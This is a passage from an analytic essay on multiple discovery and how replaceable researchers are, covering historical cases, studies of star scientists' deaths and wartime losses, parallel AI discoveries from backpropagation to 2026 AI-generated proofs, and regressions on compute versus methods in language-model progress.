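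Their entry for the electric lamp lists inventors from 1838 and 1846. The British magazine The Psychologist uses Edison and Swan as its example of inevitability, and says both patented lamps in 1879. When the lamp became inevitable therefore depends on how good a lamp must be to count.

One discovery can substitute for another, though, without being identical to it. To judge how long a discoverer's absence would have delayed the field, we only need to ask whether the other version would have served the same purpose. Mathematicians could have built on either Newton's or Leibniz's calculus alone, despite the different notations. Langley's aircraft was no substitute for the Wrights', so that entry fails even this looser test.

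A list of multiples also leaves out every discovery that had only one discoverer, so it can't show how common multiples are. The encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery* reports this criticism, and another that the theory neglects the education, focus and passion that creative people bring to their work. Ogburn answered that a list of single discoveries would prove little, because nobody has a reason to invent something that is already well known. Merton likewise thought that many single discoveries would have been multiples if another scientist hadn't seen the paper and dropped the project.

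That certainly happens, but as a general defence it makes the theory almost impossible to disprove, because a discovery with two discoverers supports it and a discovery with one can be called an interrupted multiple. Ogburn had the same problem with the wheel, which he believed people had probably invented only once. He supposed that the right conditions had existed in only one place, but he could not fully explain what they were.

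The lists may also leave out some multiples. Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* that famous scientists get more than their share of credit for work that others also did. If historians then forget the lesser-known discoverer, a multiple looks like a singleton and the famous scientist looks harder to replace.

Secret work provides a fairer test, because nobody can copy it or give up after hearing of it. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again. In the early 1770s he found how electric force weakens with distance, more than a decade before Coulomb. In 1781 he found the relation between voltage and current that Ohm published in 1827. Merton used Cavendish as evidence that discoveries don't depend on particular minds. In the long run these cases support him, but they also show that rediscovery can be slow, since 46 years passed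 before someone repeated the work on current.

Mendel's laws of heredity show that several researchers can make the same discovery almost simultaneously after a very long delay. Ogburn and Thomas list Mendel as discovering the laws in 1865 and three other botanists as discovering them in 1900. Losing any one of those three would have delayed genetics by at most a few months, yet nobody had used Mendel's findings for 35 years.

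Discoverers who worked separately may still have had the same teachers, books and data. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Malthus on population and had written to each other before Wallace sent Darwin his theory. Merton saw shared influences as part of his case, arguing that multiple discoveries showed that scientists far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single person was indispensable, but it doesn't rule out that discovery depends on a small circle of people with the right training.

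Wars have sometimes split such circles in two. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger's study of the First World War. After 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent. The titles of papers from the two sides also grew less alike each year until the war ended. If shared prior knowledge had made the next discoveries inevitable, the two groups should have kept making similar discoveries for at least a while.

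The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow from the 1930s and attracted talented students such as Vladimir Arnold. According to work by Borjas and Doran that Clancy cites, Americans did far less work in the fields these two developed than expected given the size of American mathematics. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

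These divisions do not show that either side was incapable of the other's discoveries, since each may have worked on different problems. But a problem stays unsolved if nobody works on it, however many people could solve it, and the choice of problem often seems to have depended on a few influential teachers.

### How often scientists duplicate one another

To find out how common multiples are, researchers need to examine all the work in a field, not only the famous cases. Clancy collects several attempts, including a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom. In it, 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. Assuming projects were on average half finished, Clancy puts the risk of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5 percent.

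Hill and Stein had better data, from structural biology. Scientists who work out the shape of a protein usually deposit it in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had finished similar work without knowing of each other's results. This was true of 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In the apple-tree model, a rate that low implies an average of about 0.06 discoverers per possible discovery, instead of 1.

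Multiples are even rarer among patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first, so the patent office had to investigate competing claims. It decided 1,329 such disputes between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy estimates is about 0.02 percent of successful applications.

Clancy used the figures for papers to estimate how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer gave up. If a rival has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. This assumes the odds stay constant, but they might rise as surrounding knowledge grows or fall as scientists move on to other subjects.

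Important ideas are less likely to stay undiscovered because more people are looking for them. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, which is Clancy's illustrative figure, the chance of waiting more than 20 years falls to 12 percent. The average wait would still be about ten years.

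The apple-tree model can include these differences. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries, of which 100 look promising and have an average of 3 discoverers each. The other 900 look dull and have an average of 0.1.

| | Possible | Made | One discoverer | Several discoverers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising ideas | 100 | 95 | 15 | 80 |
| Dull-looking ideas | 900 | 86 | 81 | 4 |

About 47 percent of all the discoveries are multiples, close to the 42 percent in the simple version. But the risk from losing a researcher now depends on the kind of idea. If the discoverer had been absent, somebody else would have found a promising idea 95 percent of the time, but a dull-looking one only about 10 percent of the time.

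Some of the dull-looking ideas will turn out to be important. Clancy thinks science depends most on individuals for these ideas, because few people are working on them and the next attempt may not come for a long time. A list of famous multiple discoveries will contain few of them. The same probably applies to AI. Labs soon converge on any method that visibly works, but they may leave an unpromising one to a single stubborn researcher.

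### When star scientists die

Simultaneous discoveries give only indirect evidence about absent researchers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies actual absences, caused by the deaths of 452 leading American life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still publishing or holding grants shortly before they died. Their median age was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly. They were among 12,935 elite scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies.

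The study worked as follows:

1. The researchers took each paper on which the star was last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory, in the five years before the death.
2. Software found other papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each set of related papers counted as a small subfield, and the dead scientists had 3,076 of these.
3. For comparison, the researchers built 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive. The matched papers came from the same journal and year, and had similar numbers of authors and citations.
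4. They then compared how output changed in the two groups after each death.

One star was Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003. The software found 72 papers related to one he had published in *Science* in 1998, and the researchers matched his paper with ten other *Science* papers from that year.

After a star researcher's death, papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 percent, though a change that small could have been due to chance. The increase from non-collaborators was gradual, but it fully offset the collaborators' decline within five years.

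The new work was also unusually good, judging by citations. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent of their year rose by 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from scientists who had previously done little or no work in the subfield, rather than from the star's established competitors.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. They found little sign that the stars had deliberately kept others out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the government panels that judge grant applications, and three others had edited journals. The effect was larger for more eminent stars, at about 13 percent for those with above-average citation counts and 4 percent for the rest.

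The totals exclude the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so they don't prove that nobody is indispensable. Other people's output recovered, but that doesn't mean anyone wrote what the star would have written. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions, but the growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work. So the subfield got new discoveries in place of the ones it lost, and may have been better off. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, which may have lost the papers they would otherwise have written there.

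The study also measured publications, not how long discoveries were delayed. If a star would have made a discovery in 1990 and somebody else made it in 1998, the subfield's output could have looked normal throughout. The decline in collaborators' output is better evidence about the people closest to the star. Earlier research had found that co-authors publish less after a star's death, especially if they worked on similar topics.

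### Dismissals, bombs and laboratory fires

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two disasters to compare the value of researchers with that of buildings and equipment. Both disasters hit some departments much harder than others, but not because those departments' research was going badly, so Waldinger could compare departments that had lost a great deal with similar ones that had lost little.

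Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its physical capital. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still reduced their output in the long run. Losing star scientists was especially damaging.

This is some of the best evidence that researchers can be harder to replace than the things they work with. But it only covers the effect on departments, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad. Göttingen lost the mathematicians Richard Courant and Emmy Noether, who went to teach in the United States, and the physicist Max Born, who went to Britain. Such departures could ruin a department while harming world science much less.

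The four-to-one ratio also compares equal percentages rather than equal costs, so a university choosing between hiring and building would need to know what each 10 percent costs. And a typical German department in the 1930s, especially in mathematics, needed little equipment that it could not buy again.

Losing equipment may do more harm to modern laboratories. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarises a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less, and the effect persisted. The two studies are compatible if ordinary buildings are easy to replace but custom-built instruments are not. A frontier lab's chips are standard products that any lab can order, but, like custom instruments, tens of thousands of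 them could take a long time to replace when chips are in short supply.

### From university science to industrial teams

People duplicate promising ideas far more often than obscure ones, and this is the finding that applies most directly to AI labs. Large budgets probably strengthen the pattern. A university biologist who sees a good idea may have to wait years for a grant, but a frontier lab can move dozens of people onto it within a week. Without its original discoverer, a visibly valuable method should therefore be delayed by much less than the decade in Clancy's illustration. Large budgets do less to speed up work on ideas that nobody yet thinks are valuable.

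As in the historical cases, an AI lab that loses a leading researcher can probably expect that researcher's collaborators to produce less for a while, even if the field as a whole is barely affected. But a company can offer a replacement a great deal of money, which German universities under the Nazis could not do. Researchers who leave an AI lab also usually join a rival or start a new company, so their skills stay in the field, as those of the German emigrants did.

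The finding about outsiders is harder to extend to AI. A biologist can enter a new subfield with a modest laboratory and a single grant, whereas a newcomer to frontier AI may need thousands of chips to test an idea at full scale. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where research needs so much capital that a handful of large teams do nearly all of it. Frontier AI looks more like particle physics than yeast biology. If a leading lab closed, an existing rival would probably take its place, and the field would miss out on some of the fresh thinking that outsiders brought to biology.

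The deaths also removed one person at a time, from fields with many laboratories. The dismissals in Germany came closer to testing pool scarcity, because they removed many able people from many departments at once. But Waldinger's comparison between departments can't show how much the dismissals slowed science as a whole, because a loss that affected every department equally would not appear in it.

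## Simultaneous discovery in AI research

Machine-learning researchers usually post dated papers online before a conference accepts them, and many add a note when another team has just published the same idea. These records make it easier to check whether two teams worked independently than for most older discoveries.

### Five discoveries of backpropagation

Training a neural network requires calculating whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. Backpropagation calculates this for every parameter with one run forwards through the network and one backwards. The obvious alternative, changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the network, would take a million extra runs per training step for a network with a million parameters.

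Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one parameter and the result by another.

1. The input is 2 and the parameters are 3 and 0.5, so the middle value is 6 and the output is 3. The correct output is 5.
2. The second parameter multiplies 6, so raising it by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06.
3. The first parameter multiplies 2, and the second then halves the effect, so raising the first by 0.01 raises the output by only 0.01.
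4. The software therefore changes the second parameter six times as much. Adding 0.12 to it and 0.02 to the first brings the output to about 3.74.

Step 3 reuses a number from the later part of the network, which saves nearly all the work when the network has many layers.

At least five people or teams arrived at the method or a close variant.

| Who | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Seppo Linnainmaa, Helsinki | 1970 master's thesis | Tracking how rounding errors build up in a calculation |
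| Paul Werbos, Harvard | 1974 doctoral thesis | Fitting forecasting models in the social sciences |
| David Parker, Stanford | 1982 invention report, 1985 technical report | Learning in neural networks |
| Yann LeCun, Paris | 1985 conference paper | Learning in neural networks, by passing back target values |
| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | 1985 report, 1986 paper in *Nature* | Learning in neural networks |

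The *Nature* paper acknowledged that Parker and LeCun had found variants independently. Hinton later told the writer Martin Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that several people had invented versions before Rumelhart, mostly independently, and that he himself had received too much credit. Hinton's account is fairly believable because it reduces his own credit.

Linnainmaa's thesis came out a year after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, which put many researchers off neural networks by showing what single-layer ones could not do. Linnainmaa wasn't trying to revive them, and Werbos found few people interested. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed readers what backpropagation could do. They trained a small network on 100 of 104 facts about two invented families, such as who was whose aunt. Parts of the network came to represent a person's generation and branch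 of the family, although the inputs did not specify either. Rumelhart and his colleagues also spread the method through a widely read two-volume book on neural networks.

Backpropagation still needed more data and faster machines. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten postcode digits, with about 7,300 training examples and 9,760 adjustable parameters. Many researchers later turned to other methods, and most came back only after 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network of 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million images with two graphics chips.

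If Linnainmaa had never written his thesis, neural-network research would probably have gone much as it did, because the people who revived it did not start from his work. Without Rumelhart, the field would still have had Parker's and LeCun's versions by 1985, but it might have waited longer for a convincing demonstration. Many people were evidently able to find the method, but persuading others to use it took 16 years and different skills, and several rediscoveries did not shorten the wait. For the same reason, the fact that o1's ingredients had been published is weak evidence that some lab was about to combine them.

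### Two variational autoencoders in four weeks

Researchers took up the variational autoencoder almost at once. This network learns to generate new examples, such as images of faces, by compressing each training image into a few numbers and rebuilding the image from them. One half of the network, the encoder, outputs a range of plausible values for each number, given by a mean μ and a spread σ. The software draws a random value from each range and passes it to the other half, the decoder.

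The random draw is an obstacle to training, because backpropagation needs to know how a change in μ or σ would have changed the value drawn. The solution is to take the randomness from outside the network:

z = μ + σ · ε

Here ε is a random number from a standard bell curve, and z is the value the decoder receives. If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and ε is −0.4, then z is 1.8. With the same ε, raising μ by 0.1 would raise z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 would lower z by 0.04. Backpropagation can now treat the sampling step as ordinary arithmetic.

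Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted the variational autoencoder on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted their version 27 days later, calling it stochastic backpropagation. Kingma and Welling state in a revised version of their paper that DeepMind's work was independent. That is likely, because four weeks over Christmas is very little time to derive the mathematics, build the models and write up the experiments. A third group, Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, used the same mathematical trick, now called reparameterization, in a paper at the conference where DeepMind presented its own.

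Losing either of the first two teams would therefore have delayed the field by about a month. By June 2014 Kingma, Rezende, Mohamed and Welling had written a paper together, so the separate lines of work had merged within half a year. Anyone who looked only at their later papers and careers might doubt that they had ever worked separately.

### Three versions of flow matching

In autumn 2022 three groups published nearly the same way of training image generators. Most generators at the time were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture gradually. The new methods instead teach a network to move a point from noise to data along a chosen path, in the simplest case a straight line:

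position at time t = (1 − t) · noise + t · data

velocity = data − noise

If an image were a single number, with a noise value of −1 and a data value of 3, the point would be at 0 when t is 0.25, and its velocity would be 4. The network learns to predict the velocity from the position and the time. Where lines from different pairs cross, it learns their average velocity. To make a new image, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the network's predictions in small steps. Earlier methods of this kind had to simulate the whole path during training, which was slow.

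| Name | Posted | Group | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified flow | 7 September | University of Texas at Austin | Retrains on its own paths to straighten them, so that it needs fewer steps |
| Stochastic interpolants | 30 September | New York University | Allows a general family of paths, including curved ones |
| Flow matching | 6 October | Meta and the Weizmann Institute | Also covers the paths that diffusion models follow |

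All three papers appeared at the ICLR 2023 conference, which had a submission deadline of 28 September. The deadline helps explain why the second and third came out within a week of each other. It is also good evidence that the work was independent, because the later two groups had to submit finished papers within three weeks of the Texas group's posting, which left little time to build on it. The Meta paper describes the other two as concurrent work.

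The groups had much the same starting point. Diffusion models had recently become very successful, and researchers already knew how to describe them as smooth flows. Ricky Chen, one of the flow-matching authors, had co-written an influential 2018 paper on networks that describe continuous motion. As with position interpolation and the sparse-attention methods NSA and MoBA, the shared background made several teams more likely to take the same next step. Losing any one of the three groups would have delayed the field by a few weeks. It is unknown how long the delay would have been if all three had been missing, and all of them had unusual mathematical training.

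### The transformer and its nearest rivals

The transformer is the most important AI discovery that may have come from only one team. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, nearly all at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need* on 12 June 2017. No other team is known to have been building the same network.

Most translation systems then used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, so chips that can do thousands of calculations at once spend much of their time waiting. The transformer dropped recurrence and used attention to relate all the words to one another in parallel. Others were pursuing parts of this plan:

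- DeepMind's ByteNet (October 2016) replaced recurrence with convolution, which combines each word with its near neighbours, layer by layer.
- Facebook's ConvS2S (May 2017) also used convolution within each sentence, with attention linking the translation to the original.
- Researchers at IBM and in Montreal (March 2017) used attention within a single sentence, but on top of a recurrent network.
- A Google team (2016) used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit worked on both this system and the transformer, so it is an ancestor and not an independent twin.

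ConvS2S was the closest to the transformer in purpose and date, appearing 35 days earlier. But ConvS2S needs more steps to connect two words in proportion to the distance between them, while a transformer connects any two words in one step. On a standard English-to-German translation test, the smaller of the two original transformer models scored 27.3 and ConvS2S scored 25.2. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their smaller model used about a third as much training compute as ConvS2S.

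So a rival had the same goal and a workable substitute based on a different idea. If Google's team had never formed, translation would have improved on nearly the same schedule. It is much less certain that convolutional networks would have led to today's language models, because the transformer's advantage matters most in models larger than anyone was trying to build in 2017. Attention was spreading so quickly that another team might well have tried using it alone within a year or two, but this is only a guess, since nobody needed to reinvent the transformer once the paper was out.

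Individuals seem to have mattered more here than in the other cases. In Steven Levy's 2024 account for *Wired*, Uszkoreit pushed the idea although many colleagues doubted it, as did his father, a computational linguist. Noam Shazeer joined after overhearing a conversation in a corridor and then rewrote the project's code. The account relies on memories of a project that had since become famous, which may have made the story tidier. Still, in Levy's telling, the project's success depended on a few people and some luck, though dozens of others in the field had the skills to carry it out.

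### Equal scores at the 2025 Olympiad

The cases so far involve people who had the same idea, but in a more recent coincidence, AI models from two labs produced the same result.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Students sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had marked its answers. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini, whose answers the contest's own graders had marked. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit, and both solved every problem except the sixth.

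The contest determined when both labs could report their results, so the two-day gap between them doesn't show how long replication took. One lab may have had a good enough model months before the other, but neither could have attempted the 2025 problems before the contest. DeepMind had already come within a point of gold in 2024 with a different system, which wrote proofs in a formal language and took up to three days on some problems. The identical scores are also less striking than they look, because only a handful of the 630 students solved the sixth problem, and models of somewhat different ability could all have scored 35 without it.

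Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote on X that Alexander Wei had led the company's effort, using an idea that few people believed in. Without Wei, OpenAI might have had no gold-level model that July, but DeepMind would still have had one. This is evidence that Wei was replaceable as a source of the capability, but not that others had the same idea, because neither lab published enough about its training for outsiders to compare their methods.

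### Two proofs about four hours apart

Two labs solving the same open problem at about the same time ought to be better evidence of convergence than matching exam results, because an open problem has no set date. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

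The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of a large table quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the question was whether the permanent has any such shortcut using only additions and multiplications. Both labs proved that it has none, meaning that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent outgrows every fixed power of the table's width n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰.

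They proved this with different strengths. From the figures in Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the minimum number of operations can be written as a power of n:

Anthropic: n to the power c · (log n)^(1/3)

OpenAI: n to the power c · (log n)^(1/4)

Here c is a constant that may differ between the two. Both exponents keep growing, which is all the conjecture requires, but Anthropic's grows faster, so its result is stronger.

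The difference suggests that OpenAI did not work from Anthropic's paper, since a team that had read the stronger proof would have had little reason to publish a weaker one. Four hours is also a short time to write a paper and a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. On a first reading, Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. Both papers compress the calculation and then use diagonalisation, an old way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

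Models trained at different labs can find the same proof, so similar arguments don't necessarily mean that anything leaked. After OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry, Anthropic tried its Mythos model on the same problem. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #170* that Mythos also solved it, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with another. However, Anthropic ran the test after the answer was public, so it already knew that the problem was worth trying and that the conjecture was false.

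OpenAI therefore probably had its proof of VP ≠ VNP, or most of it, before Anthropic's release. If so, the four hours between the releases show how quickly a company publishes a finished result once a rival has released its own. Either company could have found its proof first, by a day or by a month.

Both labs had chosen the problem because many experts saw it as a step towards P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that AI companies seem especially keen to settle that question. Experts had all considered the labs' problem important since the 1970s, so choosing it required none of the judgement that led Uszkoreit to bet on attention.

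OpenAI and Anthropic had already made same-day announcements on 26 October, when both said they had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026)). The hypothesis held that the number of steps needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) calls the two results independent but gives no evidence about what either team knew of the other's work.

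### A rumour and 88 hours of computing

A case from that autumn shows how news of a rival's work can lead to nearly simultaneous results. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. An unreleased model took 88 hours to solve it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

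OpenAI said it had begun only a week earlier, "after hearing a rumour" about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who also works for Anthropic. The pair had made a breakthrough on a related problem called forced Euler. *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reports that OpenAI then set around 10,000 AI agents to work, and later offered to release its result at the same time as the pair's. Had they agreed, the public would have seen two related results on one day and might have concluded that the field had advanced far enough for both groups to succeed independently, although by OpenAI's own account the pair's work had prompted its own.

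OpenAI heard the rumour before it saw any paper. The rumour concerned a neighbouring problem, but it was enough to start a project that cost millions of dollars. The mathematician Terence Tao commented that a mere rumour can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort". Nobody knows when OpenAI would otherwise have tried the problem. If it would have waited a year, a lag of about a week would understate the delay without the rumour roughly fiftyfold.

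Information may also have passed through the AI models. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used both companies' models in their research, and Buckmaster thought OpenAI's approach sounded suspiciously like theirs. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. That would be hard for anyone outside OpenAI to check. Information could not have passed between research groups this way when Kingma and Rezende were working.

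### A joint warning about cryptography

Companies can also make an announcement on the same date because they agreed to. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by 3 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had joined six other companies in a statement urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Three US government bodies also issued a joint statement on recent advances in the field.

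A statement signed jointly by eight companies can't show when any of them learned of a problem, or whether any two discovered it independently. There were also rumours over the last weekend of November, according to Quanta Magazine, that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. Anthropic then announced a far more modest result, an attack on a little-used algorithm. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. After the Navier–Stokes episode, it is easy to imagine such a rumour prompting a rival lab to start a search, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

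### Equal models and unknown methods

Matching proofs are good evidence that two labs have models of similar ability, at least in mathematics, but weaker evidence that the labs are exactly level, because many results have come from only one lab. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, credits Alpöge and Anthropic with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI alone found exactly how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Самойлова reports that it had also solved 372 problems from across mathematics by early October. Other labs may have been working towards some of these results and stopped when they were announced, as Merton would have expected, since a lab gains little from publishing a second proof. Other results may have come from only one lab because the companies gave their models different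 problems.

The matching results also don't count as separate pieces of evidence about the labs' researchers. When different human teams make matching discoveries, each match is new evidence of how widely people share the relevant ideas, but a single improvement in training can let a model prove hundreds of theorems. The paired results of October and November 2026 came from the same two companies within a month, so they may all result from one or two such improvements at each.

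The proofs also don't show where those improvements came from. Two labs could release the same proofs a few hours apart because each worked out the crucial training method independently, or because one researcher thought of it and a colleague took it to the other lab.

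## Whether compute is the scarcer input

Two labs with equally good models may have equally good researchers, similar amounts of compute, or both. The argument from fast replication ends with the claim that compute limits the pace of AI more than ideas or people do. The cleanest test would be to give some research teams extra chips and others extra colleagues, and compare their results. No lab is known to have tried this. Researchers have instead compared finished models, rebuilt old ones and looked at how labs spend their money.

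### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether the leading developers have better methods or just more compute. They collected the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

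The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that scores 50 percent has log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute raises that to 0.79, or a score of 69 percent, and a hundred times raises it to 1.58, or 83 percent. The period term is the same for all models released around the same time, so it measures methods that the whole field shares. The developer term measures any steady advantage one company has over others. The remainder measures what is specific to a single model.

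Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute multiple. Nvidia's developer term is 1.41, and 10 to the power 1.41/0.79 is about 61, so Nvidia needed about 1/61 of the compute that a typical small developer needed for the same score. Microsoft's advantage was almost as large, while DeepSeek's was only 2.3-fold. Shared methods became 7.5 times more efficient over the period. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

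At the frontier, compute mattered far more than any of this. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent, and the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent. The table divides this improvement between the terms of the equation (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding).

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
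| Methods the whole field shares | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute, but across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores. The frontier figure is so high because GPT-4.5 used, by their estimate, about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, while better methods gave only a 7.5-fold gain.

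That estimate is probably too high. OpenAI doesn't publish such figures, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's guesses, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even at the top of both ranges, chips running at a third of their maximum speed would have done about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, an eighth of the website's figure. If the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute would then contribute about 2.2 to the improvement instead of 2.9. That would still be the largest contribution, and Mertens and colleagues found that compute also dominated when they left out the website's guesses.

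The study relies mainly on one benchmark, though a test of difficult math problems gave similar results. It leaves out reasoning models, and its data stop in March 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new numbered GPT model until GPT-5 broke the pattern. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, yet it took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index later in 2025. A regression that included GPT-5 would probably give compute a smaller role.

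The figures also exclude compute for experiments. Suppose a company uses a lot of compute to test recipes, then trains a small, excellent model with the best one. The equation includes only the final training run, so it attributes the result to clever methods, even though the company found those methods partly by using more compute. Distillation can also look like efficiency, because the figures omit the compute that went into the teacher model.

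### What every leading lab already has

The regression explains differences between models, so it can't measure how much an input matters if every leading lab has it. Similarly, if every baker uses yeast, the amount of flour explains nearly all the differences in the size of their loaves, even though none would rise without yeast.

Suppose the five labs in the earlier example, with 40 able researchers each, differ only in their chips. Compute would then explain all the differences between their scores. If all 200 researchers left, every lab's scores would stop improving, but nobody could have predicted this from the data, because every lab in it had such researchers. Their contribution would be part of the constant, or of the period term if it grew over time. A finding that compute explains nearly everything at the frontier is therefore compatible with pool scarcity.

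Staff do vary more across the whole sample, which includes many small developers. All ten major developers got more from their compute than the small ones did on average, as one would expect if experienced teams matter. But the major developers may also have had better data, and the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are so uncertain that these two could have had no advantage.

Some of the effect credited to compute may even come from researchers. Investors prefer to fund labs with strong researchers, and labs save their largest training runs for the recipes they trust most. Both habits would make compute look more powerful than it is. The developer terms correct only for advantages that stay the same from one model to the next.

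### Methods that work better at scale

Rebuilding old models can show how much particular ideas contributed to AI progress. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated from hundreds of published language models that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which methods were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

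Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. Combined with the switch from the LSTM (a recurrent network common before the transformer), they gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other research for better data and ways of splitting text into tokens, and for the mixture-of-experts design. This raised the total to only 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

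Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating the trend gave an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and several hundredfold at 2023 budgets.

A change in how labs divide their compute also mattered more as compute budgets grew, and made little difference for small models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the number of parameters.

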